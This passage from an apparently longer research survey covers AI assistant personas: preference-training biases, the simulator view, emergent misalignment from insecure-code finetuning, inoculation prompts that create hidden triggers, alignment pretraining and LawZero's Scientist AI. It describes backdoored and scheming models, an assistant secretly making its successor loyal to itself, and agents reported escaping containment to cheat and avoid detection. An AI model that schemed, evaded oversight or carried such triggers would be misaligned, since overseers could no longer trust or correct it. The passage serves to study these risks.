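Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found the same tilt toward the harmless outcome in most of the tuned open-weight models in three families. The tilt was generally stronger in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 54%, while Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83%. One small Gemma model slightly favored the harmful outcome, for unknown reasons. Within each of six models, the harmful tasks that the Assistant was most reluctant to choose tended to produce the largest tilt in the coin flip.

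OLMo's developers release a copy of each model in the family from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when the tilt towards the harmless outcome appears. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version, imitation training left the output about as balanced as the base model's. The tilt appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The probability of the harmless outcome rose from about 55% in the base model to about 70%. A parallel version trained for reasoning also went through DPO, but on pairs that compared the quality of reasoning, and it developed no tilt. The tilt therefore seems to come from preference training on how an assistant should behave. The base model's middle layers already favoured the harmless outcome, but its final layers mostly cancelled this.

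This bias is a practical problem for anyone who wants a neutral predictor, because a model trained as an assistant may overstate the chance of whatever the Assistant would prefer when forecasting what people will do. Nguyen tested only coin flips that decide the user's next request, so the bias may not extend to forecasts about other people.

Tuned models can still write like base models in other settings. Besides the request for a poem about cats that turned into part of a code notebook, Marks and colleagues describe a user message that contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets. Claude Opus 4.5 continued the message as a computer program, even though it came in an ordinary conversation. But some of the Assistant's caution carries over to text in which the Assistant doesn't appear. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a document on making anthrax, with no conversation around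 it, it always changed the subject.

Tuned models are often poor at writing the user's side of a conversation. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 open-weight models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the models always chose the most probable token, most of them almost never wrote a message that reacted to the answer. They typically repeated the question or carried on as the Assistant. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, accuracy on school mathematics rose with size from about 42% to 97%, but the rate of real follow-ups stayed near zero. More random sampling raised that rate from 0% to 22% for the 27-billion-parameter model, so some of the ability survives in less probable continuations. All 11 models had gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the weakness assistant training caused. The task itself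 may also lower the rates, since a real user has little to say after a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

### Is there an agent behind the Assistant?

Such results have revived an old argument about what a tuned model is. Marks and colleagues describe several interpretations. In one, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as a role. This is usually pictured as a shoggoth, an alien monster holding up a friendly mask. Under this interpretation, even someone who fully understood the Assistant character could fail to predict what the network would do.

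On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that simulates characters, and only the characters have goals. An intermediate view adds a router, a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the router might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

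When the model continues a code notebook as a base model would, it seems to pursue no goals, which is evidence against a hidden agent with the same goals everywhere. The coin-flip result is evidence against the model being a pure predictor. Neither result is conclusive. On the hidden-agent view, the network itself may have adopted the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. Nguyen suggests training models to have different characters and testing whether the coin-flip bias changes to match.

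Comparisons of a model's features before and after post-training are inconclusive. Marks and colleagues cite one in which fewer than 1% of the features were new in the tuned model. They caution that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current methods could miss some of what post-training adds.

The benefit of giving up the Assistant depends on whether the network has goals of its own. If the network is only a simulator, replacing the Assistant character also replaces its goals. But if reinforcement learning has given the network its own goals, a user model or an amplifier trained just as heavily on rewards could acquire them too, and they might be harder to notice because the model's outputs are unfamiliar.

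### Narrow training and broad changes

Further training on a narrow task can change the Assistant much more than its developer intended. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2025 experiment in which Betley and others trained models to supply code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the user's messages in the training examples requested flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

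Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about its author. Someone who secretly inserts flaws is more likely to be malicious than someone who follows an instruction to write flawed code, so training on secretly flawed code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting. They add a request or permission for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the behaviour no longer suggests a bad character.

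Experiments that alter a model's internal activations support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the activations that were common to four unrelated kinds of training data and already present in the model before the extra training. Removing those directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, with no extra training, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

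*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits Minegishi and others with a rival explanation that doesn't require a character. Networks store many features in overlapping form, so training that strengthens one feature can also strengthen those that overlap with it. Both explanations may be right if the overlapping features include those for malicious characters.

The change in character can also alter the model's predictions about users. Nguyen repeated the coin flip with models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The user messages in that training were ordinary requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and finance training shifted the bias from the harmless task to the harmful one, and the medical training removed it. Larger Qwen models kept a weaker bias towards the harmless task.

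Requesting the bad behaviour in training prompts protects a model less well than the first experiments suggested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on flawed code that users had requested for educational purposes, and it passed the usual tests. When they reworded the test questions to resemble the training prompts, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, did so 0.3% of the time. Mixing in good data had a similar weakness. GPT-4o models trained on data that was 90% flawed code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25% of the time when asked to format their answers as Python code.

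Inoculation can also create a trigger for the behavior it is meant to prevent. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when a question used the special format of those answers. They then trained new models with a prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these models almost never gave the name without that prompt, but gave it nearly every time with it. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes led them to give the name. Training on answers the model had written itself reduced such effects in some tests but didn't reliably remove them.

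These models seem to have learned several characters, with cues in the prompt selecting among them. The same risk may apply to other training targets. Real chat logs include some reckless and abusive users. If the persona explanation is right, a model trained to imitate a narrow selection of users could behave worse in general, or only when a prompt resembles the logs.

### Lost variety

Assistant training makes a model more predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictable answers. The base models did better at choosing random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing creatively. The tuned models chose 7 too often, and their creative writing tended to be pleasant at the expense of originality.

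If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper will win 50% of rounds and lose 25%. Against a player who chooses all three equally often, no strategy wins more than it loses on average.

Across the models that West and Potts tested, better scores on common benchmarks tended to go with worse performance on these tasks. This correlation suggests a trade-off but doesn't show that one causes the other. West and Potts also chose the tasks because predictability is a handicap in them, whereas a tutor or a tax adviser should give much the same answer each time a question is asked.

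More recent work suggests that the loss depends heavily on who is speaking. Asvin and Lindsey measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token prediction as its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 0.69, and a certain prediction gives zero. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median of 0.02 on its own chat replies, which is close to certainty. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, about the same as choosing among six equally likely tokens.

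Chat replies may be easier to predict than web pages, so Asvin and Lindsey also had five tuned models read one another's answers to the same questions. Each model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. For Llama, labelling the text as an Assistant turn lowered the entropy further, while neither the author nor the label made much difference to its base model. When Llama wrote text under one persona and read it under the same persona or another, its entropy was lower if the two matched, and slightly lower still if both were the default Assistant. Tuned models also tended to settle the topic of an open-ended answer before writing the first word, which base models did not. Developers may therefore recover some variety in a tuned model's writing by moving it out of the Assistant's role, for instance by prompting it to imitate a base model.

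The stages of OLMo's training suggest a limit to that approach. After imitation training, the 32-billion-parameter model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only when the text appeared as an Assistant turn. After DPO, it was also more certain about its own text when the text appeared in the user's turn or without a conversation format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then increased this difference in certainty, most of all outside the Assistant's turn.

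## Arguments for models without an assistant character

Prompting a finished assistant to drop its role seems to recover only part of what a base model can do. Some researchers have therefore proposed more thorough changes, such as leaving the character out of training or writing it differently from the start. Most of these proposals are essays that argue from how training works, but one includes a controlled experiment that is also relevant to some of the others.

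### The model as a simulator

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Simulators*, an essay on what developers would get if they only kept improving prediction. Until then, most theory about dangerous AI had concerned agents, which choose actions to reach a goal. GPT-3 fitted that theory badly because it could plan a smuggling operation in the smuggler's voice, then write the obstacle that ruins the plan because the plot needed one.

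janus separates the simulator, which is the network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and events in the text it produces. The comparison is with physics. The same physical laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, and nobody concludes from the failure that physics hasn't mastered the course. Likewise, a wrong answer from a base model shows only that one simulated character, under one prompt, got the question wrong. janus adds what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit.

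Next-token training should give the network itself no preference about how a text ends. At each token, training scores the model's prediction and then supplies the true token regardless of the prediction, so the model can't lower its loss by steering the text towards something easier to predict. For this reason janus rejects the description of GPT as an agent that wants to predict text well. Such an agent should try to make its text more predictable and to avoid being switched off, and next-token training encourages neither. Reinforcement learning does create an incentive to steer the text, because it scores whole answers and so rewards early words that set up a good ending.

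To use a model this way, a person writes the starting conditions and lets the text run, adding one sampled token at a time, which takes a different skill from asking questions. Someone might prompt a model with the title of a paper from the distant future that solves AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. janus thinks this is a poor use of a model with finite ability, because a finished paper doesn't present its ideas in an order in which anyone could discover them. A better prompt would start a simulation of people working on the problem, with room for intermediate steps. Most of janus's work with GPT-3 consisted of long simulations, some of them hundreds of pages.

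A simulator without goals can still simulate a character with terrible ones, as the orthogonality thesis implies. janus acknowledges this and cites an argument by another writer, Veedrac, that a model that doesn't care about consequences can still produce output with the effects of an agent that does. The safety problem then lies in the prompts rather than the network. A company selling access to a simulator would have to control what every customer chose to simulate, whereas a company selling an assistant can at least try to make one character refuse harmful requests.

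janus also leaves open whether prediction training really produces a network that only predicts. The text in a prompt rarely settles the situation behind it, so many different rules could fit the training data equally well and then disagree about new cases. And a predictor trained entirely on the output of a reward-maximising agent might end up much like that agent. That last possibility has become less remote as the web fills with text from models trained by reinforcement learning.

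Few people now use base models directly, but the essay still matters for chatbots because they get most of their knowledge from prediction training, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* points out.

### A character with little settled content

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, begins from much the same picture and asks what the network had to go on when developers first told it to write the words of a helpful AI assistant. No such assistant existed, so the training text contained no record of one. The system message and the training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness settled a tone and a few rules. They left out nearly everything a novelist would want to know about a character, and the network had to fill that in.

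Marks and colleagues collected several odd outputs that look like this kind of filling in, and it is hard to see why developers would have rewarded any of them. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example in writing about AI takeover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

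Nostalgebraist argues that text about AI gradually fills in what the Assistant character lacks, and that much of this text predicts that AI will turn on people. Safety researchers add to it when they publish their fears and describe tests in which they deceive a model. Some readers thought the essay was demanding that researchers stop discussing these things publicly, but *Jan's Shortform* records nostalgebraist's denial. Nostalgebraist's remedy is a much fuller character, whose refusals and helpfulness follow from who it is. *the void* therefore argues against the Assistant as developers first wrote it, but not against a better version.

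Jan, whose post opens that discussion, thinks the essay underestimates post-training. It is no longer brief compared with pretraining, the initial training on prediction, and Jan expects a large amount of reinforcement learning to build new mechanisms. A tuned model asked to recommend a restaurant in San Francisco's Mission district would then use its information about restaurants directly, without first predicting what a helpful AI would recommend. nostalgebraist replied with evidence that tuned models represent the Assistant as a character. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and others trained a model to show particular biases. Internal features that responded to abstract descriptions of those biases then became active at the markers between user and Assistant turns and influenced the biased behaviour. nostalgebraist concedes that no comparable evidence shows the network representing itself as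 a predictor. Garrett Baker, another participant, doubts that current methods can distinguish the two accounts.

Evhub, a commenter on *the void*, illustrated the objection with a hypothetical case in which there are only two possible characters, one good and one bad. Public discussion of AI risk might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits (two bits is a factor of four), but post-training would then shift them by many orders of magnitude more, so the starting odds would hardly matter.

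### Supplying better AI characters

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) measured how much pretraining text matters by comparing four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered with a word list to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, including news reports, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved badly (for the third) or well (for the fourth). The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text.

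Each model then chose between two actions for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. A second set, about situations the documents did not cover, tested whether the effect would carry over.

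| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, which supports nostalgebraist's worry. But adding good examples helped far more, even with all the alarming text left in, so researchers who write about AI risk could offset the harm without having to stop writing about it.

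A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, and the ordinary model came close to that. The high scores may therefore reflect uncertainty about what an AI assistant would do rather than a tendency to portray one as malicious.

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, first imitation and then preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The ordinary model's odds of choosing the misaligned action were about eight times the other model's before post-training and about five times afterwards, so much of the difference remained.

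evhub's objection concerns much heavier post-training than this, however. Tice and colleagues used no large-scale reinforcement learning, and their safety examples mostly dealt with users' misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. A multiple-choice answer from a small model is also weak evidence of what a capable agent would do over a long task. Still, the method is cheap. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

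Marks and colleagues favour the same approach, especially for traits that human characters rarely need. A good AI character might be comfortable with being switched off, work alongside many copies of itself and not mind lacking a lasting memory. Fiction has few examples of such a character. Marks and colleagues regard Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes who Claude should be, partly as an attempt to write one.

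### Removing signs of personhood

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, mainly criticizes Claude's constitution in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). The constitution describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman expects a model trained on such a text to act as though it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and thinks people might find it impossible to control. He describes AI systems as "internally hollow" and wants them to stay that way. He would keep the useful assistant but train it not to suggest that it has an inner life. Microsoft won't adopt welfare measures like Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

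Marks and colleagues expect training an Assistant to deny having feelings to backfire. A network that has learned from human writing could infer that the Assistant believes it deserves moral consideration and is lying about it, perhaps under pressure. Such a character might resent its developer and sabotage its work. They similarly argue that an Assistant learns to lie if it is trained to say that it doesn't know its confidential instructions, but not if it is trained to say that it can't reveal them. For questions about feelings, one option they list is a stock answer stating that the matter is unclear and that developers trained the Assistant to give this reply.

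Under the Bayesian formula from the persona selection model, the dispute depends on the probability the base model gives each character before training. Suppose it gives 80% to an AI character that talks openly about feelings, 15% to one that has none and 5% to one that has them and hides it. Training the model to deny having feelings rules out the first character. The other two would both deny having feelings, so the training doesn't favor either, and each becomes five times as likely, rising to 75% and 25%. If the concealing character had started at 0.5% and the one with no feelings at 19.5%, the concealing character would end at only 2.5%.

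Whether denial backfires therefore depends on what the base model has already learned about AI systems that deny having feelings, and pretraining can change that. A developer who shares Suleyman's aim might do better to add documents about AI systems that plainly lack feelings than to penalize the Assistant for mentioning feelings. Marks and colleagues present their prediction as a consequence of their theory, not an experimental finding. Suleyman's argument relies on a similar mechanism, since he also expects a model's behavior to reflect what its training text implies about it.

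### Predicting the user instead

The amplifier proposal avoids the question of what an AI character should be like by having the model predict a real person. An amplifier takes the current state of some work and its user's goal, and returns the state the user would have reached with more time or resources. How well defined this state is depends on which resources the model has to assume.

If a user wants a short story, the simplest target for the model to predict is the story this person would write alone in a few hours. A developer can collect stories the user wrote this way and score the model's predictions against them. The model would then produce amateur work, and no amount of this training would make it a better writer than its user.

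The story should improve if the imagined user has a year to work on it, but nobody will spend a year on every training example, so the developer has to extrapolate. The scenario also gets stranger as the time grows. It is not at all clear what a person would produce after spending a year on one email to a manager.

If the user had money as well as time, they could hire editors and researchers. The story would then depend on people with their own aims, some of whom might cheat the user, so an accurate model has to be able to simulate deception.

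Finally, the user might give the whole job to an assistant who works for nothing and never explains why. An ordinary chatbot can be described this way, as a model predicting what such an assistant would write. Raters can say whether they like the story, but no fact about the world determines what the assistant would have written, or what it would do if given power. The only record of such assistants is the output of earlier chatbots.

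Iterated distillation and amplification is a method for reaching the second target, the user with far more time, without collecting year-long examples. A model $M_0$ first learns to imitate what the person does in one hour. The person then works for another hour with copies of $M_0$ to help, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. Each round repeats this:

$$M_{k+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, M_k)\big)$$

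Here $H$ is the person, "amplify" means giving that person the current model as a helper, and "distill" means training a new model to produce the same output directly. If the person hands out ten subtasks each time, $M_1$ is trained to reproduce 11 hours of work, $M_2$ 111 hours and $M_3$ 1,111 hours, which is more than half a working year. But no copy of the person works for longer than an hour. A novel would be written by many copies who pass notes to one another and remember nothing else, so it may be quite unlike what one person would write in a year. Errors in one model can also spread to the next, which learns from work done with the earlier model's help.

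Amplifiers are arguably safer because a person's own next steps rarely include a plot against that person. A perfect autocomplete would write something malicious only if its user was about to, so it would still help a fraudster commit fraud. Reinforcement learning weakens this protection because it pulls the model away from prediction and towards whatever earns reward. The proposal includes what its author calls a wild guess that a well-specified starting point would still help. The formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty gives the guess some support. Suppose a scheming answer earns one more point of reward than an honest one and the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of scheming by about 148. A model that starts out scheming once in a hundred answers will end up scheming about 60% of the time, while one that starts at one in a million will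 end at roughly one in 7,000. The formula doesn't apply to the many current recipes that drop the penalty.

The more serious weakness is that an amplifier is safest where it is least useful. Code completion, the most familiar example, extends its user's work by seconds or minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants to know what a doctor would say, and more time alone with the problem may not help them. The proposal's author accepts that assistants are more flexible.

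The author also tested the idea by writing the proposal with Claude Opus 4. Earlier attempts to turn an outline into prose had produced text in the chatbot's style that wasn't worth editing. This time the author used janus's trick of placing text in the Assistant's turn, so that the model continues as if it had just written that text. The author gave Claude samples of past writing and a rough outline, and Claude predicted the finished post. The author still combined several drafts, edited heavily and wrote some parts from scratch, but found the style much closer and saved a fair amount of time.

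One reader objected that Claude may have been an assistant imitating a base model. Much of a base model's value comes from its rare and surprising continuations, which an imitation could lack even if it got the style right. The reader suggested asking the model for surnames or random numbers to see whether it kept giving the same few. Researchers could also compare its token probabilities on sample texts with those of a real base model and an ordinary chatbot, or put random web pages in the prompt to see whether the output becomes more varied. The demonstration included none of these tests. The objection is plausible, since Danilov and colleagues found that role-played characters kept many of the Assistant's internal features. In any case, prompting an assistant shows little about what a model trained as an amplifier from the start could do.

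### When no person is a good enough model

Assistants and amplifiers both depend on patterns that people have supplied. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* argues that relying on these patterns will stop working once AI systems go well beyond human ability. Its example is Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asking what Finch would do is good guidance for human-scale decisions, but no text describes what he would do with superhuman powers, and he might use them badly. The author therefore wants researchers to practise aligning capable models that have no good characters to copy.

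Such a model is hard to make. Removing all moral content from the training data wouldn't be enough, because most textbooks come from people trying to help their readers, and people who write good code are considerate of whoever has to use it. A model trained without these textbooks and code would lack too much knowledge to be worth testing.

A narrower experiment would remove one virtue from a model and have researchers try to restore it. They would not be told which virtue was missing, because nobody knows which virtues a superintelligent system might lack. The author has not found a virtue self-contained enough to remove. Talkie, a model with no knowledge of moral progress since 1930, may not suit the experiment, because a developer could probably lead it to accept gay rights by appealing to personal autonomy, an idea people already held before 1930. A reader who questioned Talkie about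 gay rights found that it went along with any favourable framing. When asked neutrally, it recommended asylums for gay people instead of prison. The author attributed its agreeableness to its small size and drew no conclusion about its values.

The remaining suggestion, "pessimal pretraining", is to train a model on as much bad behaviour as possible and see how far alignment methods can correct it. Tice and colleagues tested something like a mild version by adding stories of misbehaving AI to the training text. Unexpectedly, after post-training, that model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it early on, though other ways of adding such text did leave lasting damage. About 99% of the training text was still ordinary writing, with many good characters the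 model could imitate. The proposal's author expects the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can filter out every good character.

Some readers thought the argument misjudges what a persona provides. One replied that developers don't need Finch's particular actions and could instead extend his values and way of reasoning in a direction he might endorse on reflection. The author compares this to having a class of thirty pre-schoolers vote for the kindest among them, then working out adult ethics from that child's values. It would be persuasive if a model trained on the values of *Beowulf* concluded, by reflecting on wise King Hrothgar, that animal welfare matters. This test has the same problem as the filtering experiments, because *Beowulf* is a single poem and the other text needed to make the model capable would bring modern values with it.

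Another reader thought the disagreement depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. If goodness is one of those concepts, good characters may cluster around it, and a model could extend the pattern beyond any of them. The author considers emergent misalignment, in which training on flawed code also produces praise for Nazis, very weak evidence that models have a general concept of good and bad. Someone who slips another person sabotaged code is probably unpleasant in other ways, and a model could learn that from human statistics alone. The author would be more impressed if Claude proposed a new moral cause that philosophers came to accept after serious thought. When asked for policies that would do a lot of good easily, Claude offered ones already popular with a particular circle of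 technocrats.

One reader also objects that there won't be time to test and adopt an approach so different from current practice. This reader expects superintelligence soon, from methods much like today's, which produce personas almost automatically. The author agrees that the reader may be right, but doesn't see this as a reason to think personas will be enough.

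## A formal theory of a predictor with no goals

Researchers were designing AI systems that only answer questions long before chatbots became common. An oracle AI answers questions from inside a sealed environment, while a tool AI produces information or plans and leaves people to act on them. Much of the research on oracles focused on containment, because researchers assumed the system might already be superintelligent and have its own aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considered a version for language models, in which a user describes a situation, such as a world where someone has solved a hard problem, and the model predicts what people there would write. The less likely the situation, the greater the risk that the model predicts the writing of an AI instead of a person. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1% probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. It also assigns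 a 50% probability to a brilliant solution appearing if that AI exists, and 1% if it doesn't. Given the solution, the probability that the AI exists rises to about a third, and the most accurate prediction may be whatever that AI would have written.

Scientist AI is a design for a truth predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true directly, without imagining an author who might write it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory, including a theorem about how unlikely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Scientist AI has the most developed theory of any alternative to the Assistant, but nobody has yet built the complete system.

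### LawZero's case against assistants

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, objects that developers train assistants to please people. A model trained this way learns to produce answers for the effect they will have. This results in flattery and may also result in what LawZero calls implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that the model's stated answers may not reveal. Bengio and colleagues think the base model contributes too, because a network that imitates human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

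The coin-flip experiments support part of this complaint, because they suggest that training on preferred answers can distort a model's predictions about users. But the distortion matched the Assistant's known preferences, so it is weaker evidence for hidden goals.

### Sorting text into facts and claims

LawZero's first change would be to have software rewrite every training document as a set of true statements, a process it calls contextualisation. Proven theorems, program outputs and direct measurements, such as the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, would become factual statements. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is false, but it is true that the Flat Earth Society made that claim on its website in 2025. Text that is neither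 true nor false, such as "Hello!", can be recorded the same way, because it is a fact that someone said it.

If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a base model trained on them would tend to write the same thing. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that such pages would mainly teach their system about the people who wrote them.

The boundary between factual statements and claims is not fully settled. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues would record a published scientific theory as something its authors claimed. Recording a falsehood as a fact is much worse than recording a fact as a claim. The predictor treats factual statements as certain, so no later evidence can correct the falsehood, whereas a fact recorded as a claim carries less weight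 but can still receive a high probability. The software should therefore record most ordinary sources as claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm.

### Treating claims as hidden variables

Once a claim is in the data as something a person said, its truth becomes a latent variable, which a model never observes directly and has to infer from its effects. Suppose a salesman says that a pump will last ten years, a claim the predictor gave a probability of 0.30 beforehand. The salesman would say it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Bayes' rule gives

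$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{said}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.30}{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 0.33$$

The salesman's claim is very weak evidence. The same claim is much stronger evidence when it comes from an engineer who would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true but only 0.1 if it were false.

| Speaker | Chance of making the claim | Chance the claim is true, once made |
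|---|---|---|
| Salesman | 83% | 33% |
| Engineer | 34% | 79% |

A model that predicts people's next words learns the values in the middle column, where the salesman's claim is more likely to be written, while a truth predictor is meant to learn those in the last column, where the engineer's claim is more likely to be true.

The predictor has to learn how reliable the speakers are from other records, such as how long earlier pumps lasted and what salesmen had said about them. It also has to infer who is copying whom. Ten salesmen who judged the pump independently would raise the probability to about 58%, but ten who repeated one brochure would leave it at 33%. The flat-Earth example therefore depends on the predictor inferring that thousands of pages may provide very little evidence.

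A second network, the Explainer, generates hidden variables that might account for a record. Whenever someone asserts a claim, the Explainer's output must include the truth of that claim, so the predictor always has to assign it a probability. The Explainer can also help answer users' questions. If a user asks whether a bridge will close next month, the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that inspectors have found a crack. If the predictor gives the crack a probability of 20%, and closure a probability of 90% with a crack and 5% without one, the overall probability of closure is 22%. The user can see the crack hypothesis as part of the explanation.

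It is unclear whether the hidden variable will mean what its wording suggests. Outside science and mathematics the data contain few verified facts, so the network could learn to read "x is true" as "a well-informed person would say x". This is a form of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out rather than what people would say. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the literal reading because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. A single fact about a drug can account for laboratory measurements, doctors' reports and patients' complaints in several languages. But expert opinion explains much of the same text, and the two readings differ mainly where the experts are wrong, which is where verified facts are likely to be scarce. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named drifting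 meanings when an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest.

### Training towards the posterior

The training target is the probability that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give each statement:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context the user supplies and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records. $P_0$ is the prior, a starting distribution over possible causal models of the world, which would favour models with shorter descriptions. Nobody can compute the posterior, $P_n$, exactly, so a network $Q$ learns to approximate it by minimising a loss $J(Q)$ that is zero only when $Q$ matches the posterior on every question.

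Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and never on the answers' effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If the data are poor, the posterior may give a high probability to something false, and the predictor should then do the same.

They are most concerned with confident mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, they count it as a failure if $Q$ gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes most of what one would want proved, that $Q$ converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask. Bengio describes the guarantee as lopsided because a well-trained predictor might fail to reveal something it could have worked out, but users could trust it when it was confident.

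Statements about future harm are rarely certain either way, so Bengio proposes asking about their probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability that this drug will injure someone is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior, even if it isn't yet settled whether the drug will injure someone.

### Keeping consequences out of training

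Even a model that only predicts can acquire an incentive to change the world. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian player at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes the prediction come true by throwing the game. If developers rewarded a predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts, they could be training it to do the same.

LawZero therefore requires training to be consequence-invariant, which means it may not depend on the effects of releasing the predictor's answers. Training scores the predictor against a fixed set of past records, and later events can enter only as data for a new training run. The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes the common product test of releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out better, because that selects a predictor for its consequences. The predictor may still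 forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't favour one effect over another.

Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. They consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and write $\sigma$ for one such relabelling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

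for all of them. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go right makes itself correct. An accurate predictor could therefore push the point around without ever making a bad forecast. If left and right are otherwise alike, the equation prevents the predictor from steering towards position 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. But it could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

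They prove that the posterior itself satisfies this equation. A half-trained network almost certainly doesn't satisfy it, so they require only that the training procedure treat mirror-image predictors alike. They describe this requirement as strong and hard to verify from outside. They also haven't worked out exactly how the equation relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### The guardrail

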